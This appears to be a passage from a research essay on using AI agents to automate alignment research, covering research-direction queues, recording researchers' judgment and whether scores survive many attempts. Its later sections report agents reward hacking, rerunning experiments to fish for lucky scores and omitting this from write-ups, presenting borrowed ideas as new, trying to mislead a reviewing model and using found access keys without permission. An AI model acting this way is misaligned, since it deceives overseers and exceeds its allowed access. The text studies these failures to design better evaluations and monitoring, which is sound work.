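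Having an agent select a few key papers would reduce the number of connections, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically carry out a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. Reviewers would have much less to read, but if the original papers shared a false assumption, new studies that reproduced their conclusions could score well and still be wrong.

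Before a surge, researchers can test some of these ideas on problems with known answers. They could give non-experts tasks that normally only an expert can grade, or ask agents to continue completed research projects whose results are not in their training data. They could also measure whether agents combine forecasts of related events correctly. Bowkis and colleagues also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team searches for them with AI help. This would show which errors get past different review methods, but it would cover only errors that current agents can produce and that the first team thinks to request.

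## Whether written research directions improve what agents produce

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn advised researchers to write project proposals before a surge. A research queue is a prioritized list of such proposals, each detailed enough to hand to an agent. A queue would preserve some of the human judgment that Africa expects to run short if agents choose research directions badly, but otherwise it is of little use, and people should spend the time on benchmarks, as Anthropic's researchers recommend. Two Anthropic experiments tested directly whether agents choose good directions by themselves, and their results differed.

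### Broad directions helped in April

The nine weak-to-strong agents had vague directions, which included using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and reweighting the training data. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without assigned directions, and this second team improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. According to Anthropic, it reached almost three times the human baseline, which puts its PGR a little under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the directed team.

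To track how widely the agents searched, Wen and colleagues sorted their ideas into eleven families, such as self-training and data filtering, and calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of ideas in family *i*. Entropy is zero when every idea belongs to one family and highest when all families are equally common. Without directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families and entropy fell quickly. The directed agents stayed spread out.

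Other researchers have seen the same crowding. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models' ideas cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that adding more agents may not solve this. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much assigning a topic helps. They had six models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote about automated research without assigned topics, 18% of each proposal's content was not repeated in any similar proposal. Assigning topics raised this to 59%, compared with 88% for the human papers. But it raised the proposals' coverage of the human papers' ideas only from 1.8% to 2.7%, while the human papers covered 10.5% of one another's.

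The topics therefore made the agents' proposals more varied, but not much closer to what researchers chose to do. Reviewers who did not know where the proposals came from mostly did not see those without a human counterpart as good ideas that people had overlooked. They gave these proposals 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54 for proposals that resembled a human paper. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, but the newer ones matched no more human ideas than the older ones.

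### Why specific ideas and fixed workflows did worse

During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The agents made much less progress with these than with vague directions. The pool was heavily skewed toward a few approaches such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas sounded principled but did not work, and agents committed to them wasted computing power that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

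*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that seeing early results can help a model propose better ideas. GPT-5 proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and software ran the experiments. In one condition the model produced 240 ideas without seeing any results. In the other it produced three batches of 80 and saw earlier results before writing the second and third. The batches did significantly better as soon as the model had results to learn from. A queue of 240 finished ideas would have the same disadvantage as the first condition, because later ideas could not build on the results of earlier ones.

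A fixed workflow also hurt the weak-to-strong agents. It required them to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a short test, run the full training and analyze the result, in that order. If an idea depended on an untested assumption, the workflow still led the agent into full training. Agents without a workflow tended to check such assumptions first with a small experiment.

Wen and colleagues did not validate either finding at full scale. Claude wrote the pool of ideas, so the pool's failure is only weak evidence against a queue of ideas written by experienced researchers.

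### Human ideas made no difference in August

Chen and colleagues tested ideas from experienced researchers. In 30 runs, the team of agents started from one researcher's proposal for the failure it was working on. In another 30 runs on the same seven failures, the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if another approach clearly did better after a fair trial. Both groups reached similar scores.

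With 30 runs in each group, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as the benefit in April.

The researchers then tested whether giving agents a variety of human ideas would help, using jailbreaks as the task. Some teams of agents received no human idea, some shared one, and some received five different ideas, one for each agent. After seven runs of each kind, the teams without human ideas had the highest average score, though the difference was within the margin of error. The five ideas widened the search at first. Entropy across the eight families of methods was 1.9 bits, out of a maximum of 3, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4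 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods come from the same family.

Across all ten failures, teams that searched more broadly did not score higher. The agents typically reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run and kept improving while their ideas became slightly less varied.

Chen and colleagues also required novelty directly. In one run on sycophancy and one on power seeking, agents could train a model only with methods that a judge model rated above 60 out of 100 for novelty, meaning how unlikely a researcher would be to think of them. On sycophancy, the winning method's novelty rating was 64, up from 39 in the ordinary run, and on power seeking it was 66, up from 42. Benchmark scores beat those of the ordinary run on sycophancy and matched them on power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method was much safer than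 the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model. Pushing agents away from their usual approaches can therefore uncover better methods, but someone has to check the gains on a test that the agents did not optimize for.

### What could reconcile the results

Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since the April comparison had only one team in each condition. The tasks also differed. In weak-to-strong supervision, the undirected agents settled on approaches that were not the best available. For most of the August failures, published research already pointed to methods that worked, so the agents lost little by concentrating on one family of methods. If this explanation is right, directions help most when the obvious approach is mediocre. The August agents also ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6, and may have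 needed less guidance.

The August agents also got direction from the literature survey at the start of each run, which contained a short recipe for each published method, including its objective, settings and when it would or would not help. Even the teams without a human proposal therefore started from human ideas. Chen and colleagues say their comparison therefore tests only whether a person needs to choose among human ideas, not whether those ideas help. In two sycophancy runs without internet access, the team with a survey closed 29.4% of the safety gap and the team without one closed 20.7%. But these were single runs, and repeated runs of the same setup varied by more than this difference.

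A survey of this kind can partly replace a queue of written research directions, and agents can write the survey themselves. It would be much less useful for a problem that nobody has published on.

### Neither experiment let agents choose the problem

In both experiments, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The human-written directions were only about how to raise the score, which is where agents can most easily learn from their own results.

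There is some evidence that agents are weaker at deciding what to measure. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the references behind 152 papers from a leading machine learning conference and a broad research direction for each. They scored how much of each paper's idea the model reconstructed, from 0 to 1. More specific directions raised the scores. In samples of 20 papers of each type, the model scored 0.49 on empirical analyses, 0.32 on new methods and 0.18 on benchmarks and evaluations. These scores measure resemblance to one published idea, and a different idea could be just as good. But if the pattern holds in alignment, agents need the most help with deciding what to measure, and both experiments supplied that decision.

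*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote complete papers about them. Giving it one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of work it produced. AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a less closely related study of product ideas, found that having people identify the problem and AI propose the solution produced more varied ideas than almost any other strategy.

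### What a queue entry should contain

These results favor entries that specify the question and the measurement in detail but leave the method open. Restricting the method can make results much worse, even when the restriction sounds reasonable. When Chen and colleagues limited agents to ordinary supervised training on sycophancy, the agents closed 4.5% of the safety gap, compared with 26.4% when they could use any training method. Each condition was again a single run, but the difference is large.

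The measurement needs more detail because agents tend to default to conventional choices. Even when Si, Chu and colleagues gave the model a paper's full idea, its experiment plans scored only 0.36 for resemblance to the original researchers' plans. The model often chose popular models and standard metrics over ones suited to the question. A sensible entry therefore names the models, the data, the metric and a hidden test, and lists the ways a good score could mislead.

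An entry also needs a budget and a rule for stopping. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching telecom support tickets, a person still had to monitor the agents and decide when to end each run, and the agents favored small local improvements over larger redesigns. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets in advance what its main result must show and stops once the evidence supports the idea. An entry should also state when to give up, since an agent that stops only when it succeeds may continue until a lucky result looks like support.

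The example below concerns a deception detector, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is saying something it believes to be false. Internal activity differs between model families, so researchers cannot directly use a detector trained on one family with another. They can, however, reuse the training data, the choice of which layer to read and the method for setting the alarm threshold. The example uses models and a public benchmark that Chen and colleagues also used.

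| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | If researchers develop a detector recipe on three model families, does it also catch lies in families they did not use? |
| Reason it matters | A company will want to use the detector on a new model before it has many confirmed lies from that model. If recipes do not carry over, success on past models is weak evidence that the detector will work on the next one. |
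| Metric | A lie is an answer under pressure that contradicts what the model consistently answers without pressure. The score is the share of lies caught when the detector flags 1% of honest answers. Agents try to raise the lowest score among the three families. |
| Hidden test (reviewer's copy only) | Run the final recipe once on Phi-4-mini and Olmo-3-7B, using newly written scenarios. It carries over if its score on both is at least 80% of its average on the development families. It fails if either score is below 50% of that average. Anything else is inconclusive. |
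| Models and data | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-2B, with questions from the MASK benchmark. Collect at least 300 lies and 2,000 honest answers per family. For a new family, the recipe may train the detector on true and false sentences that the model writes on request, but not on its lies under pressure. |
| Budget | Five agents for 48 hours, with one graphics processor each. Model use costs about $960 at the August rate. |
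| Stopping rule | Stop after 12 hours if no recipe beats a model that only reads the answers. Otherwise, stop when 30 recipes in a row fail to raise the score by two points. Report a failure as a result. |
| Known pitfalls | The detector may recognize pressure instead of lying, so include pressured questions that the model answers honestly. A model that does not know the answer is not lying. Agents may resubmit a recipe until chance raises its score, so repeat the best one with new random seeds. |
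| Reviewer | Someone who has built such a detector and did not write this entry. They keep the hidden test, read the final code, and inspect 50 missed lies and 50 false alarms. Allow 20 hours. |

With 300 lies, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish success on the hidden test (56% or more, if the development average is 70%) from failure (below 35%).

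Writing such an entry might take a researcher a day and cost $1,200 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid, which is more than the agents' model use costs. Suppose agents without an entry produce a useful result 20% of the time. Counting only model use, each useful result costs $4,800, and an entry would have to raise the success rate to 45% to pay for itself. If every project also needs 20 hours of review, costing $3,000, the success rate would only have to reach about 26%. Queues are easier to justify when review is expensive, because reviewers read fewer useless results when projects are better chosen.

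### An experiment that would settle the value of queues

Researchers could select 32 areas of alignment, half with established benchmarks and half without. In each area, four teams of identical agents would work with the same budget and literature survey. The first team would know only the area and choose its own question. The second would receive a one-sentence problem, the third a full entry by an experienced researcher, and the fourth a full entry by an AI model. Reviewers who did not know which team had produced a result would judge whether it was correct and important, and would record how long the review took.

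If results from the same area correlate at about 0.5, a comparison across 32 areas would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two kinds of team. Model use would cost about $123,000 at the August rate. Spending 20 hours reviewing each of the 128 results would cost another $384,000, which may be why nobody has published such a comparison.

If the agents that chose their own questions did as well as the rest, people could stop writing queues. If one sentence worked as well as a full entry, people should write many short problem statements. If the human entries clearly worked better than the AI-written ones, especially in areas without benchmarks, that would justify taking experienced researchers away from their own experiments to write a queue before the surge.

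## Whether researchers' judgment can be recorded and passed to AI agents

A queue entry records what a researcher thought about a project before it began. Once agents start work, they face decisions that the entry does not cover, such as whether to believe a surprising result. An experienced researcher could often make such a decision in a few minutes, but a company with thousands of agents might have only a few dozen experienced researchers. The company would need to pass on their judgment in a form that agents can use without consulting the researchers.

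### What researchers know but rarely write down

Papers mostly describe experiments that worked. Researchers also learn a good deal from the ones that failed, but this knowledge tends to stay in their heads or in private notes. Someone who has built a deception detector like the one in the example entry would be suspicious if the first version caught 99% of lies, because the lies in the data might be longer than the honest answers. After three failed recipes, they would have a sense of whether the idea is wrong or only the settings. They might also notice that the entry's definition of a lie is too narrow.

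Jaffe and Sherburn divide research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TastyBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Mahajan and colleagues, groups experimental design and the analysis of results as "tactical" taste. For alignment, it helps to divide taste further, because a model could be good at one part and poor at another.

| Part of research taste | Example from the detector project | A possible test |
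|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Is it worth knowing whether recipes carry over to new model families? | Have agents rank proposals, and check later which ones proved useful |
| Choosing a measurement | Does this definition of a lie cover the deception people worry about? | Mix flawed metrics with sound ones and ask agents which to reject |
| Designing experiments | Which layer of the model should the detector read first? | Measure how much computing power agents need to reach a given score |
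| Judging results | Is a two-point improvement real? | Repeat the experiment many times and compare the outcome with the agent's verdict |
| Deciding when to stop | Do three failures rule out the idea? | Continue some abandoned approaches and see how many would have worked |

### Agents design experiments well when they can see a score

*TasteVal* tests experimental design separately from programming. The model under test describes experiments but writes no code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them on one graphics processor and reports the results. The model has 40 hours of processor time to get the best score it can on each of eight tasks, which cover areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. It sees its score on validation data but not its final test score.

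Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two people on each. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline. The comparison uses

compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed,

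where both times are for reaching the same score. If the two runs end at different scores, the lower one counts. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would need about 17 hours to get where the best expert got in 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of processor time, has doubled only about every 15 months and isn't accelerating. Models have therefore recently improved mostly in how quickly they reach a good result.

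The transcripts also show a weakness in how Claude Fable 5.1 ran experiments. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

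Jaffe and Sherburn created versions of four of the tasks that withheld the validation data and the scoring rule. On these versions, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried these versions, which might have slowed them too. Opus 5.0 built its own tests, often from public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested its work on a part of the training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

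### Agents did badly on two more open-ended tests

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong baseline. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for the fact that it slowed training. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

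Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns at all. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new.

Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training still did not match it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method, which works, but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Fable 5 also did not match the paper, even when Epoch gave it the full text. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pass on judgment through documents alone, because an agent can learn from a paper which idea works, but usually not how to tell a broken implementation from a bad idea.

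*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes the open-ended evaluations in which reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The team took the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions: how well researchers can control a language model's personas, and how to detect that the data in a table has shifted. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate GPU credits. Each submission's original authors then graded the agent's paper on a six-point scale. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

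The agents did all the engineering without trouble, and the authors found their initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed course in the remaining 110 hours.

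Suppose one of six hypotheses is correct, and a quick test has a 30% chance of detecting it. An agent that drops every hypothesis after one failed test will discard the correct one 70% of the time. If it ran three independent tests of each hypothesis before dropping it, it would discard the correct one 34% of the time.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made many of the same mistakes.

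### Why these results need not conflict

In *TasteVal*, the model normally knew what it had to improve, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. The agents in the Kirgis study had no such score and had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Epoch's agents had a score, but they had to match a method that researchers had considered worth publishing. *TasteVal* compared models with what one expert could achieve in 40 hours of processor time, which is a much easier standard to meet.

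A model can meet that standard by quickly combining published techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. In a contest run by the AI company Prime Intellect to train a small language model in fewer steps, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, also without a fundamentally new method.

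The studies also used different models. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of only 0.84 on *TasteVal*. Opus 5.5 might therefore do better on the open-ended questions too, though we can't tell from its *TasteVal* score by how much.

In all three studies, agents misjudged how much a result proves. They kept improvements that might have been noise and discarded ideas after weak tests. A researcher could write a one-sentence rule against each mistake, but agents may not follow it for long. Kirgis and colleagues set a minimum time for exploration, which their agents acknowledged early on and later ignored. Software could enforce some rules, for instance by recording an improvement only after the agent has repeated it with three random seeds. Most of what researchers know is harder to reduce to a rule, so they would have to pass it on through examples.

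### Logs and decision records

The easiest examples to collect are the code, results, meeting notes and messages that a project already produces. If the team keeps its failed attempts, an agent can see how often people tried an approach before dropping it. But these records seldom include options that people rejected in conversation, or the reason for a choice that seemed obvious at the time. If the notes record only that a team stopped work on a detector in March, an agent can't tell whether the results were bad or the person building it went on leave.

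Extracting lessons from logs also takes time. The Kirgis team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs of a handful of runs, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team has published the expert reviews and the logs from one of the two questions. These are useful examples of poor judgment, but agents would also need examples of good judgment.

A decision record adds the reasoning behind each important choice. The researcher writes down the options, which one they chose and why, the result they expect, and what would change their mind. For example, someone working on the detector might write that they will spend two more days on the current recipe, that they see a 30% chance that the detector will catch 60% of lies, and that they will stop if it still flags honest answers given under pressure. They have to write this before seeing the result, because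 people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it.

A record that takes ten minutes to write would cost $25 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers. Fifty researchers who each wrote five a week would produce 12,500 records in a 50-week year, for about $310,000. The records would still miss whatever people cannot put into words, and the reason someone gives for a judgment is not always the real one.

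Researchers have begun to test models on such decisions. *DesignTaste* (2026), a study of visual design, describes a benchmark called *The Tasteful Agent*, in which a model chooses a course of action at decision points from engineering and research tasks without knowing what happened next. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic ran a similar test using real research sessions. Anthropic rated the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 above the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and the step proposed by Claude Mythos in 60%. These results are impressive if the ratings are right, but a step that looks better may not lead to a better result, and checking would require carrying out both steps.

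Agents may also benefit from writing such records themselves. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often began to predict results in numbers and list the conditions under which it would cancel an experiment. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so it may not have improved. The extra thinking could also have helped for reasons other than these records.

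### Comparisons, reviews and interviews

Researchers can also compare pairs of proposals, which takes less effort than explaining a decision. A standard statistical model turns many such comparisons into a quality score for each proposal. It assumes that

P(a researcher prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two proposals. If A scores one point higher than B, researchers should prefer it about 73% of the time. The comparisons leave out the reasons, however, and two bad proposals still produce a winner. A model trained on them might learn to favor confident writing.

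*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, and finds them worse at it than human researchers. According to a reply in the forum discussion of this result, the researchers agreed with one another more than chance would predict only after they had discussed and adjusted their judgments, which the models had no opportunity to do. The human standard in this test is therefore partly a product of the discussion.

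Citations offer a way to rank research without asking experts. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an account of the *TastyBench* project, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper's total citations grow. Models predict which papers will score well on this measure. Jaffe and Sherburn mention another 2026 paper, *AI can learn scientific taste* by Tong and colleagues, that also evaluates judgment by ranking completed papers. Citation velocity favors improvements that many other researchers can quickly reuse. An alignment paper showing that a popular honesty test is invalid might score poorly, even if it prevented years of wasted work.

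Annotated reviews record more, because the reviewer marks a passage, explains what is wrong with it and says how much it matters. Kirgis and colleagues compared AI reviews of their agents' two papers with experts' reviews, and the AI reviews identified many of the same flaws. But the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, mostly responding by adding caveats. The reviewer's estimate of severity therefore seems especially worth recording. A collection should also include reviews of good papers, because an AI reviewer that rejects everything would have looked accurate on these two. Even a thorough review covers only the finished paper, not the experiments that the researchers considered but never ran.

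An interviewer can ask about particular decisions in those experiments, such as what first made someone doubt a result or what a beginner would have done instead. Such questions probably bring out more than questions about research in general. The answers depend on memory, and people may be unaware of some of their own habits. To test whether interviews help, a team could give the transcripts to half of a group of agents and compare how closely each half's choices in new cases match the researcher's.

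General background may not help much. Zhong and colleagues found that giving models more information about a field greatly affected how widely their proposals ranged, but had much less effect on how closely the proposals followed human research. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring the models up to the human level either. The models were better at finding the directions researchers would pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches, so interviews should probably focus on concrete choices.

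### Training models on judgments and on results

Developers can turn any of these records into training data, with the situation as the input and the researcher's choice as the desired output. A fine-tuned model would not have to keep pages of instructions in context for six days. But a bias the model has learned is harder to find and remove than a bad rule in a document. A fair test would use topics and researchers that were not in the training data. Otherwise the model might pass after learning only that one researcher likes interpretability, without learning when to doubt an interpretability result.

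Models can also learn to predict the results of experiments, which requires no human opinions. An agent that can predict a result confidently does not need to run the experiment and can spend its budget on less certain ones. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from *TasteVal*. The model read the task, the planned experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same run with their scores, then predicted the new score. For each prediction,

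scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores.

If the score usually changes by two points between successive experiments in a run and a prediction is off by one point, the scaled error is 0.5. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61. Scores vary even between identical experiments, so a perfect predictor would still have an error of at least about 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

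Predicting an experiment's result does not involve judging whether the experiment is worth running. Any flaws in what the experiments measure also carry over to the predictions, a problem Bowkis and colleagues raised about honesty tests.

A related test, *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?*, hides the main claim of a safety paper and asks a model to fill it in. The hidden claim could be a definition or an argument as well as an experimental result, so this test comes closer to conceptual work. To check for memorization, the author also asks the model to recall as much as it can about the paper from only its title and list of authors. The test treats the paper's original claim as the right answer, but that claim may be wrong.

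### When experts disagree or share a mistake

Low agreement among experts does not prove that they have no judgment worth recording. If each expert picks the better of two proposals with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, two experts agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

If each expert is right 60% of the time (*q* = 60%), two experts agree only 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Yet a majority of five such experts would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. A model trained on many people's choices could average out their errors in the same way.

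An AI agent that learned researchers' judgment would also learn the errors they share. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research as a task where human judgment is systematically flawed. They add that fields correct such errors less well when hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology. They mention structured methods for improving judgment, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the answers and then revise their own. But they expect these methods will probably not be enough.

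Discussion could make judgments less accurate if everyone defers to the most persuasive person. A team could check for this by recording judgments before and after a discussion and comparing both sets with how the projects turn out.

Good human judgment may also be wrong for agents. A researcher may be right to drop an idea after two failures if each attempt takes a week, but an agent that can make an attempt in an hour should often try more times. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents already have this problem. Agents learn from human data and seem to underestimate how much they could do in the hours they have left. Decision records should therefore state how long each attempt took, so that an agent can adjust for its own speed.

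### Continuing finished projects from their logs

In one test that Bowkis and colleagues propose, researchers would give an agent the logs of a finished project, including intermediate documents, meeting notes and code, and have it continue the work. They would compare its progress with a human baseline rather than measure its agreement with experts. Using weaker models with earlier training data would let researchers include more projects, but the results would be less informative about the best current agents.

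The same setup could show which records are worth keeping. One agent might receive only the code and successful results, a second the failed attempts as well, and a third also the reasons for each decision. If the reasons help, the third agent should abandon dead ends sooner or reach a sound result with less computing power. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each run, so running 30 projects in three versions would cost up to $270,000 in model use.

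The logs would need careful editing, since a folder name or a late addition to the notes could reveal which approach succeeded. The scoring can't simply reward agents for doing what the original team did, because another approach might be better. Reviewers would have to judge the result each agent reached, ideally using experiments that neither the agent nor the original team had run. Finished projects contain few examples of a team correctly deciding to give up, so the test would also need logs from abandoned projects.

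## Whether evaluation criteria hold up under thousands of attempts

Agents do their best research when they can see a score, so the score has to stay reliable while they try to raise it. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, suggests that part of what people call agents' lack of taste is a gap between the score and the quality it is meant to measure. A benchmark can have such a gap for years without doing much harm, because a research team might compare only five methods and think carefully about each one. Agents compare hundreds and keep whichever scores highest, which favors methods that got lucky or that exploit a flaw in the test.

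### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and the random noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score will be about 5.3 points (2.65 standard deviations) too high. With five methods, it would be only about 2.3 points too high.

Real methods differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average method is real. If quality and noise are both normally distributed,

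real share of the lead = *q*² / (*q*² + *e*²),

where *q* is the standard deviation of true quality across methods and *e* is that of the noise. If *q* is 6 points and *e* is 2, 90% of the lead is real. If both are 2, only half is. Choosing the top scorer therefore works well early in a run, while agents are trying very different methods. Later, when most attempts are small variations on one method, luck explains much more of each new record.

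These figures assume independent noise, so they are too pessimistic when every method is tested on the same questions. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own software, which searches for good machine learning models and used to report the best of dozens of test scores. The inflation grew with the number of attempts but reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicted, because most of the noise affected all the candidates alike. The software also typically ran for 120 seconds on a 60-second budget, which distorted the results more. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both problems, its win rate against two competitors fell from 59% to 34%, and reporting the best test score accounted for only about 5 of those 25 points.

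Agents can also reuse a large test set many times without much harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) had agents improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, showing them only their scores. Performance on hidden data improved along with the visible scores throughout. But each visible test set had at least 5,000 examples, while the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used for alignment failures average about 200. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 questions and 3.5 with 200. The result may therefore not hold for alignment benchmarks of the usual size.

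### How agents have gamed their scores

In the weak-to-strong experiment, Wen and colleagues saw several forms of reward hacking, in which agents raised their score without doing what it was meant to measure. On the math data, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. On the coding data, they grouped programs by which model had probably written them and learned which groups were usually right, or ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also tried many random seeds and built on the luckiest model, and they inferred some of the correct answers from small changes in the score that the scoring service returned.

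None of the researchers had predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, agents found ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, agents planned their submissions more carefully and continued as before.

Methods that exploited patterns in the math and coding data also did well on the harder test questions designed to catch such shortcuts, presumably because both sets contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove these patterns, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They eventually ran the main search on the chat data because it was harder to game.

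*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut that they are free to ignore. In one task, agents predict a value for each record, and records from the same source, such as a particular user, appear in both the training data and the public test. Looking up a source's earlier values gives a better public score than any honest prediction, but it doesn't help on a hidden test with new sources. Judge models classified 57% of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking, and in most of these the agent had noticed the problem. Adding a rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6 percentage points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment made no difference.

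Instructions are therefore a weak defense, at least for the early-2026 models in that study. Agents may also break rules outside the dataset. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents trained on the test set, submitted a model someone else had already tuned, or used without permission access keys they had found.

Chen and colleagues found much less gaming in their study of ten alignment failures. A monitoring model read the full records of all 1,601 attempts afterwards, and a second model confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals (some attempts involved more than one of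 these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating the monitor noticed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. But the rate is low enough to suggest that the environment's design matters a great deal.

### Using several benchmarks at once

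Part of that design was to score each failure on three to five benchmarks. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the safety gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Three larger teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. All of them raised their score on it, but their winning methods barely changed the average score on benchmarks the teams had not seen.

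When scores are combined with the geometric mean from the August study, a method that fails on any one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents can't ignore the hardest one. But this mean is very sensitive near zero. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and luck raises its result on a third from 0% to 1%, the combined score jumps from 0 to 15%. This gives agents a reason to re-run a method that nearly works, so evaluators should repeat the weakest benchmark several times before they accept a new record.

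The formula also becomes too strict when there are many goals. In two week-long runs, Chen and colleagues had agents fix ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The untrained models were already fairly safe in most respects, and one failure with little room to improve could have reduced every method's score to zero. They therefore used

score = (share of failures improved) × (geometric mean over the improved failures).

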